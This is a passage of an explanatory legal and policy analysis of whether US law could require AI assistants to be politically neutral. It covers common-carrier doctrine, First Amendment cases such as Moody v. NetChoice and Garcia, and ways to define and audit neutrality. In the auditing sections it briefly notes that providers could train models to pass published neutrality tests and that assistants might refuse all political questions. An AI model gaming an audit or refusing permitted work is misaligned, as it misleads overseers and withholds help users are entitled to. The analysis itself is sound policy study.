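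But a business could have a common carrier's duties even if it altered what customers brought. The RNC's brief quotes the law professors Ganesh Sitaraman and Morgan Ricks, who write that literal carrying was never the test, and that courts applied the same principles to warehouses, inns, wharves, mills and cotton gins. Mills, for example, turned customers' grain into flour. On this view, an assistant that tidies up the prose in a campaign group's leaflet is processing material that the customer brought, and could owe the same service to the group's opponents.

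The comparison with mills is weaker when the user supplies less of the material. Someone who asks "Should my state require voter ID?" supplies six words, and nearly everything in the answer comes from the provider's model. Similarly, a miller who also supplied the grain would be selling flour rather than a milling service. So the history of mills supports a duty to edit leaflets for both sides, but it offers little support for regulating the assistant's own account of an issue.

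The Ohio court's comments about legislatures are more encouraging for supporters of a duty. The judges acknowledged that the test in *Munn*, the case on grain warehouses, is "plainly broader" than the one Ohio courts use when there is no statute. Under the *Munn* test, a legislature could point to the public's reliance on the largest assistants without having to show that they resemble traditional common carriers such as railways.

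The court also accepted that Google's dominance, along with concerns about viewpoint discrimination, might justify "narrowly tailored legislation designed to promote transparency or address demonstrable harms". A disclosure duty would promote transparency. An access duty could address a demonstrable harm if a legislature had evidence that providers were turning customers away for their opinions. An answer duty would be much harder to call narrow, because it would apply to everything an assistant writes about politics.

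In *Google Search Isn't a Common Carrier (duh)*, Goldman (2026) doubts that the ruling leaves legislatures much room to act. The court warned that giving Google carrier status "would not avoid First Amendment scrutiny; it would trigger it". It had no statute before it, so its remarks about legislation don't bind later judges.

The court also suggested that treating search engines as common carriers under state law might conflict with federal policy, which classifies them as information services. A state law that treated AI assistants as carriers would invite the same challenge, but a law passed by Congress would not.

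## Would the US Constitution allow a law requiring viewpoint neutrality?

A law requiring AI assistants to give politically neutral answers would probably be unconstitutional, unless courts decide that the answers are not speech. Legislatures have more room to regulate whom a provider serves and what it tells users about its product.

The First Amendment prohibits Congress from abridging the freedom of speech, and courts apply the same limit to states and cities but not to private companies. If OpenAI closed a customer's account because the customer supports voter ID, the customer could not sue OpenAI for violating the First Amendment. A legislature could pass a statute prohibiting such closures, but OpenAI could then challenge the statute under the First Amendment by arguing that it interferes with the company's own speech.

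### How courts test a law that affects speech

A judge first asks whether the law burdens speech. If it doesn't, the government needs only a rational reason for it. If it does, the judge usually applies one of two tests.

Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech because of its subject or viewpoint. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive law would serve that interest, and few laws pass this test. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that burden speech for reasons unrelated to its content, such as a limit on loudspeaker noise at night. The government needs a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the law must not burden much more speech than that interest requires.

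A law requiring even-handed answers about voter ID would probably face strict scrutiny, because an official would have to read an answer to know whether the provider had complied.

### Forcing a business to carry someone else's message

Most of the relevant precedents concern businesses and groups that the government ordered to carry other people's speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court sorted these cases by whether the business or group was expressing something of its own that carrying the other speech would change.

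In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in any newspaper that attacked them. The Court did so even though it spent six pages on the complaint that a few media empires could manipulate public opinion, and showed some sympathy for it. People make almost the same complaint about the largest AI providers today.

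The Court extended *Tornillo* to a utility in 1986. Pacific Gas & Electric mailed customers a newsletter with their bills, and California had ordered it to also include a consumer group's material. The company won even though it was a regulated monopoly, so a statute declaring ChatGPT a utility or common carrier would not by itself take away OpenAI's right to control its own message.

In *Hurley* (1995), the organizers of a St. Patrick's Day parade in Boston turned away a gay and lesbian group, and Massachusetts required them to admit it. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the organizers could exclude a message they disliked, even though they had let in nearly everyone else and the parade had no single theme. A company whose assistant will discuss almost anything can make the same argument for excluding views it dislikes.

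The Court upheld government requirements in two other cases. In *PruneYard* (1980), it let California require a shopping mall to admit people handing out leaflets, because the owner was not expressing anything and had not objected to what the leaflets said. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools wanted to keep military recruiters off campus because of the military's hiring policies. The Court held that a school is not speaking when it hosts a job interview. It noted in *Moody* that this reasoning would not have applied if the law had affected the schools' classes. An institution can therefore be a speaker in one part of its work and not in another, which is the best argument for treating a provider's sign-up page differently from its assistant's answers.

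*Turner* falls between the two groups. Cable companies use editorial discretion when they choose channels, so requiring them to carry local stations raised a First Amendment issue. The Court still upheld the requirement in 1997 because its purpose was to preserve local broadcasting, not to balance opinions.

### *Moody v. NetChoice*

Texas's H.B. 20, passed in 2021, prohibits social media platforms with more than 50 million monthly American users from removing, demoting or otherwise restricting posts because of their viewpoint. Florida passed a law with similar aims the same year. Two trade associations, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, challenged both. One federal appeals court blocked most of Florida's law. Another, the Fifth Circuit, sided with Texas and held that moderating posts is not speech.

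In July 2024 the Supreme Court set aside both decisions without ruling on whether either law was valid. The associations had brought facial challenges, which ask a court to strike down a law as a whole. To win on free-speech grounds, they had to show that a substantial number of the law's applications were unconstitutional compared with its legitimate ones. The lower courts had looked almost entirely at Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. Nobody had worked out whether the laws also covered direct messages or services such as Uber, and if so, with what effect.

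All nine justices agreed to send the cases back. Justice Elena Kagan, with four others, went on to say that Texas would probably lose over the main feeds. Facebook and YouTube rank, label and remove posts according to written standards, and Kagan treated the resulting feed as the company's own expression, even though users wrote the posts. It made no difference whether viewers thought the company agreed with a particular post. (The Ohio trial judge who let the Google case go forward in 2022 had found it important that nobody would take a search result for Google's opinion.)

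Texas's purpose hurt its case more than the details of the law did. The state wanted to correct the mix of viewpoints on the platforms. Kagan wrote that this interest fails even intermediate scrutiny, because a state may not interfere with private speech to advance "its own vision of ideological balance." Texas had described its goal as preventing viewpoint discrimination, but Kagan answered that courts use that phrase for something governments may not do. A private speaker who prefers some views to others is exercising the freedom the First Amendment protects.

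Justice Clarence Thomas objected that this discussion was unnecessary to the decision, and lower courts may give it less weight for that reason. But they can see from it how five justices were inclined to vote.

The Court left two relevant questions open. It did not consider feeds that respond only to what users do, with no content standards of the company's own. It also did not decide whether the Constitution allows the part of H.B. 20 that bars a platform from acting against a user because of the user's viewpoint, even one expressed elsewhere. That provision is the closest the Texas law comes to an access duty.

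Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Kagan's opinion but wrote separately about AI. She thought the First Amendment would protect a company's choice to remove posts promoting a certain candidate, even if an algorithm written by its staff did nearly all the deleting. She left open whether a human being with First Amendment rights has chosen to exclude a point of view when a company's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a language model works out what counts as hateful. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*, three other justices also raised the issue.

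Barrett also asked whether foreign ownership should matter, since foreign companies abroad have no First Amendment rights. If executives in China decide how DeepSeek's models handle politics, DeepSeek could have a weaker defence than OpenAI against the same law.

### The Texas and Florida laws since 2024

The Supreme Court left both injunctions in place when it returned the cases to the lower courts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *SCOTUS Moody Ruling a Win for Online Platforms* (2024), so neither state won permission to enforce its law.

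The Texas case has moved slowly. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit told the trial court to find out which services H.B. 20 covers and how each of them moderates content. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton*, the trial court had allowed only thirty days for gathering evidence, because the associations had said they needed no more facts. CCIA's *Litigation to Protect Online Speech* shows that in January 2025 the associations added a challenge to particular applications of the law, the narrower approach Barrett had recommended. In August 2025 they filed a brief on the law's scope.

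In its amended complaint, CCIA (2025) still asks the court to strike down the whole law. It argues that H.B. 20 mainly regulates the feeds, so the whole law is invalid if its regulation of them is. The case was still undecided at the end of November 2025, more than four years after it began. A state that passed a broad neutrality law for assistants could expect a similar wait, since a court would have to examine chat, search summaries, coding tools and deployers' products separately.

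### Is an assistant's answer speech?

*Moody* was about companies that arrange other people's posts, but an assistant composes its own sentences. That difference could strengthen a provider's claim, because writing is usually more expressive than arranging, or weaken it, because no person wrote the sentences.

The best-known ruling on the question, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, did not involve politics. A mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal trial court in Florida, refused to dismiss the case on that ground.

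Judge Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller assert her customers' rights. But the company still had to show that the chatbot's words were speech. It had compared the chatbot to video game characters and to people on social media, and Conway found that it never explained how they were alike. Citing Barrett's questions about AI, she wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at this stage that the output was speech.

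*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, emphasizes the words "at this stage", which left Judge Conway free to decide differently on a fuller record. The parties settled before she could, and *Garcia* binds no other court. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) had urged an appeals court to step in quickly, because early rulings on a new medium can become the default for decades.

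#### The case for weaker protection

TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a brief in *Garcia* that a model's output is not speech because it lacks human intent. The clinic reasoned that the model produces its output by applying statistical methods to its training data.

The law professor Peter Salib makes a more careful version of the argument in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that a model has no constitutional rights and that the user did not write the answer. He doesn't regard the answer as the provider's speech either, any more than a child's remarks are the parents' speech, because the provider built a system that can produce almost any sentence, including many that its staff have never thought of and would reject. Salib would still give AI output some protection, similar to what courts give loudspeakers and other tools that help people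 speak and listen. His main concern is laws against dangerous output, and his argument is easier to accept for a weapon recipe than for an account of the abortion debate.

#### The replies

Corbin Barthold, then a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, answers the point about intent in *AI + 1A* (2026), arguing that a provider makes editorial choices when it selects training data, sets a model's objectives and decides what the model should refuse. EFF, a digital-rights group that filed its own brief in *Garcia*, likewise thinks that people who picture a chatbot as a talking robot overlook the human choices behind its words. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) draws on the Supreme Court's 2011 decision that video games are speech because they communicate ideas, as books and films do.

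The providers' own documents support this side's argument about political answers. Kagan relied on Facebook's written standards as evidence that the company was making expressive choices, and OpenAI's Model Spec is at least as detailed about politics.

The argument is much weaker for a lean that nobody intended. If a model favours one side because of an imbalance in its training text that the provider never noticed, it is hard to say what the provider chose. A company that deliberately tuned its assistant to help one party would therefore have a strong First Amendment defence, stronger than that of a company whose assistant tilted by accident. This is awkward because supporters of a neutrality duty fear deliberate manipulation most.

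Listeners' rights avoid the problem because they do not depend on finding a speaker. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), one of Barthold's examples, the Court struck down a law that let the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The ruling rested on the American reader's right to read it. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) panel in September, Barthold gave the simpler example that people have a right to read Aristotle even though Aristotle has no First Amendment rights.

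This is a strong argument against a law that bans certain answers. It is somewhat weaker against an answer duty, which might only add an argument the assistant had left out, and so take nothing away from the reader. The Supreme Court relied on the rights of viewers and listeners when it upheld the fairness doctrine in 1969. Barthold calls that decision a stain on the Court's record and thinks its reasoning about scarce frequencies was wrong even for broadcasting. The better objection to an answer duty is that officials would decide which arguments every reader must see.

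Even people who favour regulating chatbots see that danger. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), who spoke on the same panel, described government control over the information and viewpoints people see as probably the largest First Amendment danger in this area. Iorio also said that much of what developers do is not expressive, and that courts will have to sort out which parts are expressive. A judge could easily accept both points by letting a parent sue over a chatbot designed to keep children talking while protecting the chatbot's answers about taxes.

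More rulings are likely. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defense in a suit by a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. That court could decide whether ChatGPT's output counts as speech, though the facts are very different from those of a dispute about neutrality.

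### Hosting, recommending and the four duties

Volokh's distinction between hosting posts and recommending them helps separate the four duties. A platform hosts a post when it delivers the post to people who went looking for it, for example by visiting the author's page. It recommends a post when it selects the post for people who did not ask for it. Volokh based his argument for neutral hosting on *PruneYard*, *Turner* and *FAIR*, and called the argument "far from open-and-shut."

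*Moody* supports Volokh's view that companies have a right to choose what they recommend, since a feed is mostly recommendations. It did not test his view that a law could require neutral hosting. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) reports that in August a federal trial court in San Jose, denying motions by several large technology companies, treated blocking speech as protected and recommending it as unprotected. Techdirt argues that the decision is badly wrong. The decision is hard to reconcile with what Kagan wrote about ranking, unless the court meant feeds driven purely by user behaviour, which *Moody* left open. If higher courts adopted it, blocking would be protected and recommending would not, the reverse of Volokh's view, and an access duty would become harder to defend.

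#### Access duty

An access duty limited to accounts, prices and speed of service has the best chance of surviving under Volokh's theory and *FAIR*. Requiring OpenAI to accept a gun-rights group and a gun-control group on the same terms would not change what ChatGPT tells anyone else. Volokh also points out that some jurisdictions already forbid businesses open to the public from discriminating by political affiliation or ideology. H.B. 20's protection for users could serve as a model because it concerns a person's beliefs rather than what the platform publishes.

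The duty becomes more doubtful once it reaches particular requests. A provider's model writes the campaign group's leaflet, whereas a law school only gives a recruiter a place to speak. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples, since the websites would be her own expression. A provider could similarly argue that it would accept the group as a customer but would not write that leaflet. Its claim would be weaker than the designer's in one respect, because she planned to work on each site herself, whereas no one at the provider reads the leaflet before the customer gets it. No court has decided how much that matters.

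The law itself would also have to be viewpoint-neutral. Volokh argues that a legislature can't protect some viewpoints from discrimination and leave out others, so an access duty limited to mainstream parties would probably fail. Providers would also have to give neo-Nazis accounts, unless they had a reason other than viewpoint to refuse. A provider could still exclude a whole subject. Texas's lawyer told the Supreme Court that under H.B. 20 a platform could remove every post about al-Qaeda, but not just the favourable ones. On that reading, a provider could lawfully ban campaign material if the ban covered all candidates.

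#### Disclosure duty

A disclosure duty is almost as likely to be upheld. Under *Zauderer* (1985), the government may require a business to give customers factual, uncontroversial information about its services, so long as this is not unduly burdensome. In *Moody*, the Court told the lower courts to apply that test to the parts of the Texas and Florida laws that made platforms explain their decisions to users whose posts they removed. The Eleventh Circuit, in the Florida case, had thought that explaining millions of decisions a day would discourage platforms from moderating, while the Fifth Circuit, in the Texas case, had thought that platforms could expand the complaint systems they already had.

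Telling users that a chatbot has instructions to argue for a candidate takes a single notice, which is a much lighter burden. Making a provider announce that its model "leans left" would be riskier, because the provider may sincerely dispute it. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation, since this forced them to speak on contested political questions. A law that asked for the instructions themselves, with no political label attached, would be safer. (The Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement relies on the law of deception, but it has met free-speech objections as well.)

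#### Source duty

Whether a source duty would be constitutional depends on the legislature's purpose. A rule against demoting newspapers for their politics in Google's results would closely resemble the Texas law, and choosing sources for a summary is recommending in Volokh's sense. A rule against Google using its summaries to deprive publishers of readers could be defended under *Turner* because it would aim to protect competition. EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* reads *Moody* as leaving room for such competition rules and for rules that give users more control over what they see.

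Courts could still strike down a politically motivated rule even if legislators presented it as commercial regulation. In *Moody*, Kagan quoted the sponsor of H.B. 20 as saying that "West Coast oligarchs" were silencing conservatives, and she used such statements as evidence of the law's purpose.

A narrower duty covering only requests for specific sources might avoid the problem. If a user asks for a named policy institute's report on voter ID, an assistant that fetches it is doing something close to hosting. A law could bar providers from refusing such requests because of the institute's politics and still let them choose their own sources in all other cases.

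#### Answer duty

An answer duty is the least likely to survive in court. The provider couldn't be treated as a host, because the assistant isn't passing on anyone else's post. The Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies written by other people, and an answer duty would go further by controlling what the provider's own product writes. A state would also struggle to name a purpose other than political balance, which the Court rejected in *Moody* even under intermediate scrutiny, the easier test for a state to meet.

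A neutrality law would have its best chance of being upheld if courts extended *Garcia* and held that a model's political answers are not speech. That ruling would remove the main constitutional objection to the law, but also to a law requiring assistants to praise the governor. The only remaining objection to the praise requirement would be that it violates listeners' rights, and a court that struck it down for that reason would have to explain why those rights did not also apply to the neutrality law.

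## Can political neutrality be defined well enough to enforce?

Neutrality can probably be defined well enough to catch flagrant favouritism on a stated task, but not to settle close cases. A provider has to be able to tell in advance what a law requires, and an official has to be able to judge afterwards whether the provider complied. People who want neutral assistants have at least four rules in mind: treat matching requests alike, cover significant views in proportion, don't take sides, or give the answer that opposing sides approve of equally. An assistant that wrote leaflets for supporters of voter ID but refused to write them for opponents would clearly break the first rule. In harder cases the four rules give different results, and an answer can satisfy any one of them even though most people would call it biased or useless.

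### Equal treatment of matching requests

Paired-prompt tests apply the rule that changing the political side of a request shouldn't change the quality of the help. An official who uses this rule only needs to judge whether two replies are equally good, not know the right answer on voter ID.

But two equally bad replies also pass. When Amayuelas and colleagues graded pairs, they counted refusals of both requests as "even-handed", so a model that refused everyone would get a perfect score. (Anthropic counts refusals separately.) The rule also fails when two requests match in form but one position has far less evidence behind it. If one user wants an essay arguing that vaccines cause autism and another wants the opposite, the assistant could make the essays equally well supported only by inventing evidence. Anthropic allows for such cases by promising the best case for "most viewpoints", but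 somebody still has to decide which viewpoints qualify.

It is also unclear how alike two replies must be. Anthropic notes that models would rarely pass a test that required words like "although" in the same position in both replies, while a test of length alone would miss persuasive wording. It chose a standard in between. A regulator could not demand a perfect score either, because even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its idea of objectivity did not score zero for bias under its own grading rules. A law would need a tolerance, and any particular number would be somewhat arbitrary.

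### An invented audit

Suppose a regulator sends an assistant 400 requests from each side of politics, and the assistant refuses 24 from side A (6%) and 12 from side B (3%). These numbers are invented, but a newspaper would report a result like this as "twice as likely to refuse".

The gap is 3 percentage points. If the two sets of requests are independent samples, its standard error is

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 400 + 0.03 × 0.97 / 400) ≈ 0.0146, or about 1.5 points.

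The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.1 to 5.9 points, so it just excludes zero. Under a stricter test, which allows for the fact that refusals come in whole numbers, an even-handed assistant would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. Competent statisticians hired by the regulator and the provider could therefore reach opposite verdicts. With 1,600 requests per side and the same rates, the interval would shrink to between 1.6 and 4.4 points.

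A larger sample doesn't help an auditor choose which kinds of request to test. Suppose the regulator's 400 requests were 300 for policy essays and 100 for attacks on named politicians, and a second auditor reversed those proportions.

| | Refusals, side A | Refusals, side B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy essays | 7% | 1% |
| Attacks on politicians | 3% | 9% |
| First audit: 300 essays, 100 attacks | 6% | 3% |
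| Second audit: 100 essays, 300 attacks | 4% | 7% |

The assistant behaves identically in both audits but appears to disfavour a different side in each. Neither mix of topics is obviously wrong. A regulator could copy the mix found in real conversations, but it would need the provider's records, and the mix would change with the news. Anthropic's test counts every topic equally, though the company concedes that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance to the public.

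The wording of prompts creates the same problem within a single topic. Amayuelas and colleagues found large differences among prompts, even when they removed the randomness from the models' choice of words. An official who wanted a particular verdict could probably find prompts that produced it. Publishing the prompts in advance would prevent this, but providers could then train their models to pass.

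### Proportional coverage of significant views

Another rule is to give each significant view space according to its standing. OpenAI's Model Spec and Wikipedia both use versions of this rule. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two measures an auditor could use. Coverage is the share of the views people actually hold that an answer includes. Validity is the share of the views in the answer that people actually hold. Suppose people hold five views on voter ID, and an answer presents three of them plus one that nobody holds. Its coverage is 3/5 and its validity is 3/4. An auditor needs both measures because a model could raise its coverage by listing every possible position, including ones nobody holds.

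Neither number shows whether each view got the right amount of space. The right amount depends on whether the standard is public opinion, expert opinion or published sources, which can differ widely. Wikipedia uses prominence in reliable sources, but people can still disagree about which sources are reliable.

The origin of Covid-19 is a case where this went wrong. Sanger, in *Revive the original neutrality policy*, recalls that in the first years of the pandemic, Wikipedia's editors either banned mention of a laboratory leak or labelled it a conspiracy theory. By 2021 there was significant discussion of it among mainstream scientists. An assistant that followed the sources then considered reliable would have made the same mistake and still passed an audit based on those sources.

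*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) describes research that found a moderate negative correlation between how many legitimate viewpoints models cover and how politically neutral they are. A provider that improved its model by one definition of neutrality might therefore make it worse by another.

### Not taking sides

Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, wants it to return to a simpler rule: readers should not be able to tell which position an article's writers take on a controversy, even if one side dominates universities or the mainstream press. An assistant could follow this rule and still answer at length.

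Its weakness is that people can turn a fact into a controversy by disputing it. Sanger objects to Wikipedia's statement that Donald Trump made many false and misleading statements, because Trump and many of his supporters would disagree. By the same reasoning, if a politician misquoted the unemployment rate and supporters insisted the figure was correct, an assistant could only report that others said it was wrong.

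Sanger accepts that no encyclopedia can represent every view, because "there are many cranks in the world". So under this rule, too, someone has to decide which views to leave out, though Sanger would exclude far fewer than Wikipedia's editors do.

### Equal approval from opposing sides

Jonathan Stray's proposal lets people on each political side judge an AI's answers. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define this approach formally in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They first discard any answer if another has higher approval from one side and at least equal approval from the other. From the remaining answers, which economists call the Pareto frontier, they choose the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides.

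In an invented example, one answer about voter ID wins approval from 80% of supporters and 40% of opponents, while a rival wins 60% and 58%. Each does better with one group, so both pass the first step. The rule then selects the rival because its gap between the groups is 2 points, not 40. A rule that maximized average approval would prefer the first answer, by 60% to 59% if the groups were the same size and by more if supporters were the majority. An answer with 50% approval from each group would have no gap, but the rule would discard it because the rival does better with both.

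The rule can also require a bad tradeoff. If a third answer won 90% of supporters and 57% of opponents, the rule would still select the one with 60% and 58%, giving up 30 points on one side to gain one on the other. A survey might not detect that one-point gain, since with 100 raters on each side, each percentage has a margin of error of nearly ten points.

To find out whether such answers exist, Stray and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. The questions came from Reddit posts. The most successful format had one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about the trade-offs. Its average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.68 from the more conservative side and 0.69 from the more liberal side, and the rule selected it on 12 of the 20 issues. On average, people's approval of it was less than 10% lower than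 their approval of answers arguing only for their own side.

This is good evidence that an assistant can satisfy people who disagree with each other. But the researchers tested only eight kinds of answer, so they can't know how much better an answer could do. The result was also weaker on some issues, such as abortion, where the balanced answer got 26% less approval from conservatives than one that argued only their case. One participant rejected the balanced answer on school vouchers because there were "not two sides of this coin".

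The survey question also matters. Participants rated one-sided answers that favoured them almost exactly as fair as balanced ones, but approved of the one-sided answers more. A regulator would have to specify the question as well as the passing score.

Someone must also decide who counts as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing positions by how many people hold them. If an answer has room for four positions, a statistical method can guarantee a place to any group that broadly agrees and makes up at least a quarter of the population. This takes the decision away from editors, but it would offer no guarantee to a group of 10%. Stray adds that someone could plant text to make a position look more popular than it is.

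Critics of formal equality object that treating a weak group and a powerful one alike preserves the stronger group's power. Stray and colleagues reply that minorities gain from equal approval, because a small side counts as much as a large one. They add that people often disagree about which side is more powerful.

### Why full neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues argue that no definition can fully succeed. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. The midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, held by moderates. Saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Even if an assistant were neutral, nobody could prove it, because nobody can foresee all the consequences of its answers or be certain of its makers' intentions.

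They also give technical reasons. Training text and human raters introduce biases, and even without these, a model chooses words partly at random, so one that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer.

These arguments are convincing against a law that requires assistants to have no political bias at all, but weaker against one that names the sides, the task and the test, because an assistant can treat two named groups alike without being neutral about everything. Courts also routinely infer intentions from evidence without being certain. Fisher and colleagues themselves quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and they propose eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer, three to an assistant's overall behaviour, and one to the whole market.

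| Technique | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to answer | Withholds useful information, such as a minority's legal rights |
| Avoidance | Giving related facts without answering directly | Frustrates users, and the chosen facts can imply a view |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Long answers, and disputes over what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | Labelling a slanted answer as slanted | The slant can still influence people |
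| Uniform neutrality | Answering alike whoever asks and whichever side is the subject | Rules out useful personalization |
| Reflective neutrality | Matching each user's own politics | Reinforces what users already believe |
| System transparency | Publishing the assistant's known biases and their sources | Leaves the biases in place |
| Neutrality through diversity | Having many assistants with different leanings | Users may not know the leanings, or may get confused |

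Uniform and reflective neutrality require opposite behaviour. An assistant that told conservatives that voter ID is sensible and liberals that it is unfair would satisfy reflective neutrality but violate uniform neutrality. A statute that required only "neutrality" would leave a court to choose between them. The two forms of transparency belong under a duty to disclose information rather than a duty to answer in a certain way. No single provider could supply diversity.

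Fisher and colleagues recommend choosing a technique to suit the question. They would have an assistant answer "Where can I vote?" directly, present several views on a contested policy, and refuse a harmful request. This advice is sensible for a provider, but a regulator would have to check each choice. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) says that researchers still need to find out which of the techniques are feasible and which users value.

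### When the facts are settled

Balance can mislead people when the evidence is one-sided. If a television debate pairs one scientist who says vaccines are safe with one person who denies it, viewers may think experts are evenly split. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, call this false balance and say it spreads misinformation "under the guise of objectivity". They describe an alternative in which each position gets as much weight as its evidence supports, for example by inviting more scientists than deniers.

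An assistant may not have to leave out the minority view. In an experiment on climate change, *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* found that falsely balanced coverage mainly affected how much people thought scientists agreed. A message about the actual consensus, shown with the coverage, neutralized this effect. An assistant could similarly describe a fringe claim and state how few experts accept it.

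Stray is more permissive about the flat Earth. He would not have an assistant hedge about the Earth's shape in ordinary conversation, but would have it include the best flat-Earth arguments for a user who believes them, or if a major policy debate depended on the question. He hopes the better evidence will persuade people. Stray and colleagues expect equal approval to push models toward accuracy, because people object to misleading arguments from the other side, but have not tested this. Their survey covered only questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, and left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing.

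A law could copy that division and require balance only on questions of value. But many political questions involve both facts and values. Someone who asks whether voter ID is a good idea is asking both how many eligible voters lack identification, which is a factual question, and how much inconvenience is acceptable to prevent fraud, which is a question of values. People also disagree about whether a fact is settled, and often about which sources can settle it. If a regulator kept an official list of settled facts, political groups would compete to get their claims added. The list would also need a procedure for removing mistakes, as the laboratory-leak dispute illustrates.

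### One assistant in many countries

In Sanger's hypothetical, an article in an American encyclopedia of politics could take a right to own guns for granted and discuss only its limits, because the Constitution protects that right. The same article would look strangely biased in a British encyclopedia. An assistant used worldwide needs a way to determine which set of opinions to be neutral among, and the user's language or location is an imperfect guide.

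Stray gives a harder example. Researchers found that models gave different answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to, depending on whether people asked in Armenian or Azerbaijani. Equal treatment seems to require the same answer for everyone, but it doesn't determine which one. Equal approval at least offers a way to choose, by surveying both peoples, though the best available answer might satisfy few people in either group.

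Left and right can be misleading categories even within one country. Stray and colleagues found that Americans' views on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the main liberal–conservative divide. An audit that compared only Democratic and Republican requests could miss a slant on those issues.

### Who would judge

Software is the cheapest way to judge neutrality, but it is inconsistent. DeepSeek's model and Claude, for example, disagreed about the same encyclopedia articles. A more careful definition might not help much. When Vlahos and colleagues repeated some of the ratings without their written definition of neutrality, the models gave the same rating 86% of the time. The disagreement seems to come more from the models than from the definition.

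Two graders can also apply the same rule differently, as Anthropic found when it used its own model and GPT-5 as graders. A provider could therefore fail with one grader and pass with the other.

Panels of people from opposing sides have a better claim to legitimacy, because neither side has to trust a company or an official with the ratings. But they are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model, and officials would still choose the issues, the prompts and the passing score. Appointing members of both parties to a commission would reduce the risk that one party manipulates those choices, but it would leave out people who support neither.

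### Imprecise standards in existing law

Supporters of a duty can reply that the law has never required perfect definitions. Juries decide whether drivers took reasonable care, and regulators once decided whether a railway's discrimination was "unjust". British broadcasters must follow a rule of due impartiality, and the American fairness doctrine lasted almost forty years without a formula for balance. Vague standards often become clearer as courts and regulators decide cases.

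This is a good answer to the claim that neutrality is too vague for any law, but it is less reassuring about the effects on speech. *AI's Political Architecture* notes that many people believe the fairness doctrine led broadcasters to avoid controversial subjects. Similarly, a provider unsure where the line was could have its assistant refuse political questions. That would satisfy a test of equal treatment but make the assistant less useful to everyone, so the regulator would have to penalize unnecessary refusals too.

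Imprecise standards also work best when a decision-maker can judge a single event, such as a car crash or a broadcast. An assistant gives millions of different answers, and one bad answer may be an accident. A regulator would have to look for patterns, and only large ones would be safe to act on. In the invented audit, the verdict on refusal rates of 6% and 3% depended on the statistical test and the mix of requests. If the assistant had instead refused about 40% of both essays and attacks for side A, and about 3% of both for side B, changing the mix of essays and attacks would not have changed the verdict.

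## How free should companies be to choose an assistant's values?

Even if a law could catch flagrant favouritism, companies would still decide most of what their assistants tell people about politics. The case for leaving them that freedom is strong for an assistant's own answers, but weaker when a company uses it to turn customers away or to hide instructions from them.

### What the providers say they want

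The best-known American providers all say they want fair answers, but they describe fairness differently and leave different amounts to deployers.

| Provider | Stated aim on political topics | What deployers can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Objective by default, but can take a side when asked | Nearly any political default, within fixed safety limits |
| Anthropic | Even-handed, and reticent about Claude's own opinions | They can ask for one-sided material but can't turn Claude against its users |
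| Google | Several points of view, unless the user asks for one | They can write their own instructions but can't deceive people about elections |
| xAI | Truth-seeking, even if the answer offends people | They can write their own instructions, subject to a short list of prohibited uses |

OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in October 2026, still lets deployers and users override its political defaults. Constantin reports that OpenAI keeps firm limits only where people need protection. Those limits include OpenAI's (2025) ban on using its models for manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes", which Mowshowitz found unchanged a year later. So a deployer can have the model argue against voter ID, but presumably can't have it trick the other side's voters into staying home.

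OpenAI holds its own product to a stricter standard than it sets for deployers. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it promised not to use system messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. It encourages deployers to follow similar transparency principles but doesn't require them to.

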